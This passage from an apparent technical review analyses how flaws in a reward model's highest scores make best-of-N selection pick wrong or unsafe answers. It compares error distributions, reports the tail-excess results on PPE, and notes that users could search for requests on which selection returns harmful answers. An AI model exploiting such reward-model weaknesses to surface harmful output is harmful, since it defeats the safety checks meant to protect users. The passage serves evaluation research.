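The weight N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's quantile. An answer at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all fall below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N answers could be the winner. The winner comes from the top 1% of scores unless all N answers fall outside it, so the probability is 1 − 0.99^N, or 47% for N = 64. A random pair of answers includes one from the top 1% only 2% of the time.

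A small defect among the highest-scoring answers can greatly reduce the accuracy of best-of-N selection. Suppose an answer at quantile u of the reward model's scores is correct with probability u, except that only 20% of answers in the top 1% are correct. Best-of-11 then picks a correct answer 83% of the time, the highest rate for any N. The rate falls to 61% for best-of-64 and 26% for best-of-256. Without the defect, best-of-64 would pick a correct answer 98% of the time. The defect barely affects pairwise accuracy on random pairs.

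The formula implies that quality can decline as N grows only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or moves in only one direction. In either case, an evaluator can stop at the first N where an extra sample no longer helps. A defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N is around 1/δ, so a test with 32 answers per prompt can't rule out a decline at N = 1,000.

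#### Three kinds of error

Whether Q falls at the top depends on the errors. Gui and colleagues assume that the score is a bounded true reward plus an independent error. An extremely high score could come from a good answer or from a large error, and the shape of the error distribution determines which is likelier. Suppose half the answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The probability that an answer is correct, given its score, is:

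| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 50.5% |

The normal, Laplace and Cauchy error distributions compared here all have a scale of 1. With normal errors, each further point of error is much less probable than the last, so a very high score is strong evidence of a correct answer, and best-of-N keeps improving. With Laplace errors, each further point is less probable by the same factor, and the improvement levels off. Cauchy errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors aren't much rarer than very large ones. A high enough score then gives almost no information about the answer, and best-of-N returns to the quality of a random answer.

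Whether errors are independent of correctness matters as much as the shape of their distribution. Suppose that errors are normal but have twice the standard deviation for incorrect answers. An answer with a score of 5 then has a 1.5% probability of being correct, because incorrect answers produce most of the extreme scores. Best-of-N can therefore do worse than picking at random. In one simulation with errors of this kind, quality declined even though the reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

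#### Tail calibration against rank accuracy

To detect these failures, Gui and colleagues compute the *tail excess*, the average true reward of the answers the reward model scores highest minus the average over all answers. A negative value means that the top-scoring answers are worse on average than random ones. They tested this on the public answers from PPE, with 13 learned reward models, five tasks and 32 answers per prompt. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they used half the data to compute the tail excess of the top four answers and choose a limit on N, and the other half to check whether the limit helped.

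The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. For one reward model, quality peaked at N = 2. For three others, any selection lowered quality, and with InternLM2-7B, taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. In the six combinations, limiting N raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points. A softer selection rule, which doesn't always take the highest-scoring answer, did nearly as well.

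A negative tail excess predicted very well where a limit would help. Given one case where a limit helped and one where it didn't, the tail excess ranked them correctly 98.3% of the time. Ordinary rank accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. A measure of how far the scores spread at the top, which used no information about which answers were correct, did worse than chance.

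The failures in these data weren't confined to the tail, so this near-tie doesn't show that the tail is unimportant. Frick and colleagues found that InternLM2-7B ordered only 44% of code pairs correctly, so an average over all pairs was enough to reveal the problem. A reward model like the one in the example above, which is good everywhere except in the top 1%, would separate the two measures, but four answers out of 32 are too coarse a sample to detect one.

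The result also helps explain why calibration error performed poorly. Expected calibration error averages over all answers and depends on the scale of the scores, whereas best-of-N ignores the scale and depends mostly on the highest scores. Only calibration by rank among the highest scores is directly relevant to predicting how good the answer picked by best-of-N will be.

The results for InternLM2-7B also conflict between uses. The language model trained on it came third out of nine in the human votes that Frick and colleagues collected. It could reasonably be chosen to improve a chat assistant, but should be avoided for selecting programs. The average over all prompts supports using it for chat, and the result in its worst category shows the problem with using it to select programs.

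### Answer quality and safe behaviour

Most of these studies measured whether optimised answers were more popular or more often correct. Few measured whether a system refuses to help with a crime or avoids misleading its users. A reward model that predicts popularity or correctness well may not predict these behaviours.

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing refusals directly. Their prompts included a safety category from RewardBench, which covers requests a system should refuse and requests that only look harmful. Accuracy on these prompts had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the outcome on the same prompts for best-of-N, and 0.53 for PPO. Accuracy on difficult chat prompts predicted the safety outcome about as well, at 0.71 and 0.52. But the "true reward" was another reward model trained on similar data. If all ten failed to recognise some kind of harm, the experiment would have counted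 the harmful answers as good.

The human votes in the study by Frick and colleagues can't fill this gap, because the study removed unsafe prompts from the training data and potentially harmful conversations from the benchmark of human preferences. *RewardBench 2* includes 450 safety prompts, and the top reward model gets 96.7% of them right. However, none of the tasks that Malik and colleagues used to compare benchmark scores with best-of-N performance measures safety, so the correlation of 0.87 is evidence only about the usefulness of answers. *R-Align* tested its policies on mathematics, science, coding, instructions and general conversation, but not on safety. Le and colleagues tested reward models on harmlessness but trained no policies on them.

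The length penalty experiment is more informative about one kind of unsafe behaviour, because it measured overconfidence in the trained language model. It also tested whether the model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, and found no significant change. Both tests used a single small model with 3 billion parameters.

A reward model can order most safety pairs correctly and still select unsafe answers. Suppose a language model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and the reward model scores the rare harmful answer highest. Without selection, a user gets the harmful answer in 1% of attempts. With best-of-64, the user gets it whenever it appears among the 64 samples, which happens 47% of the time. A reward model that orders 97% of safety pairs correctly could still make this mistake on 3% of harmful requests, and users who want harmful answers can search for those requests.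 To measure this risk, an evaluator should run the selection on harmful requests, at the N planned for deployment, and report results for the worst groups of requests as well as the average.
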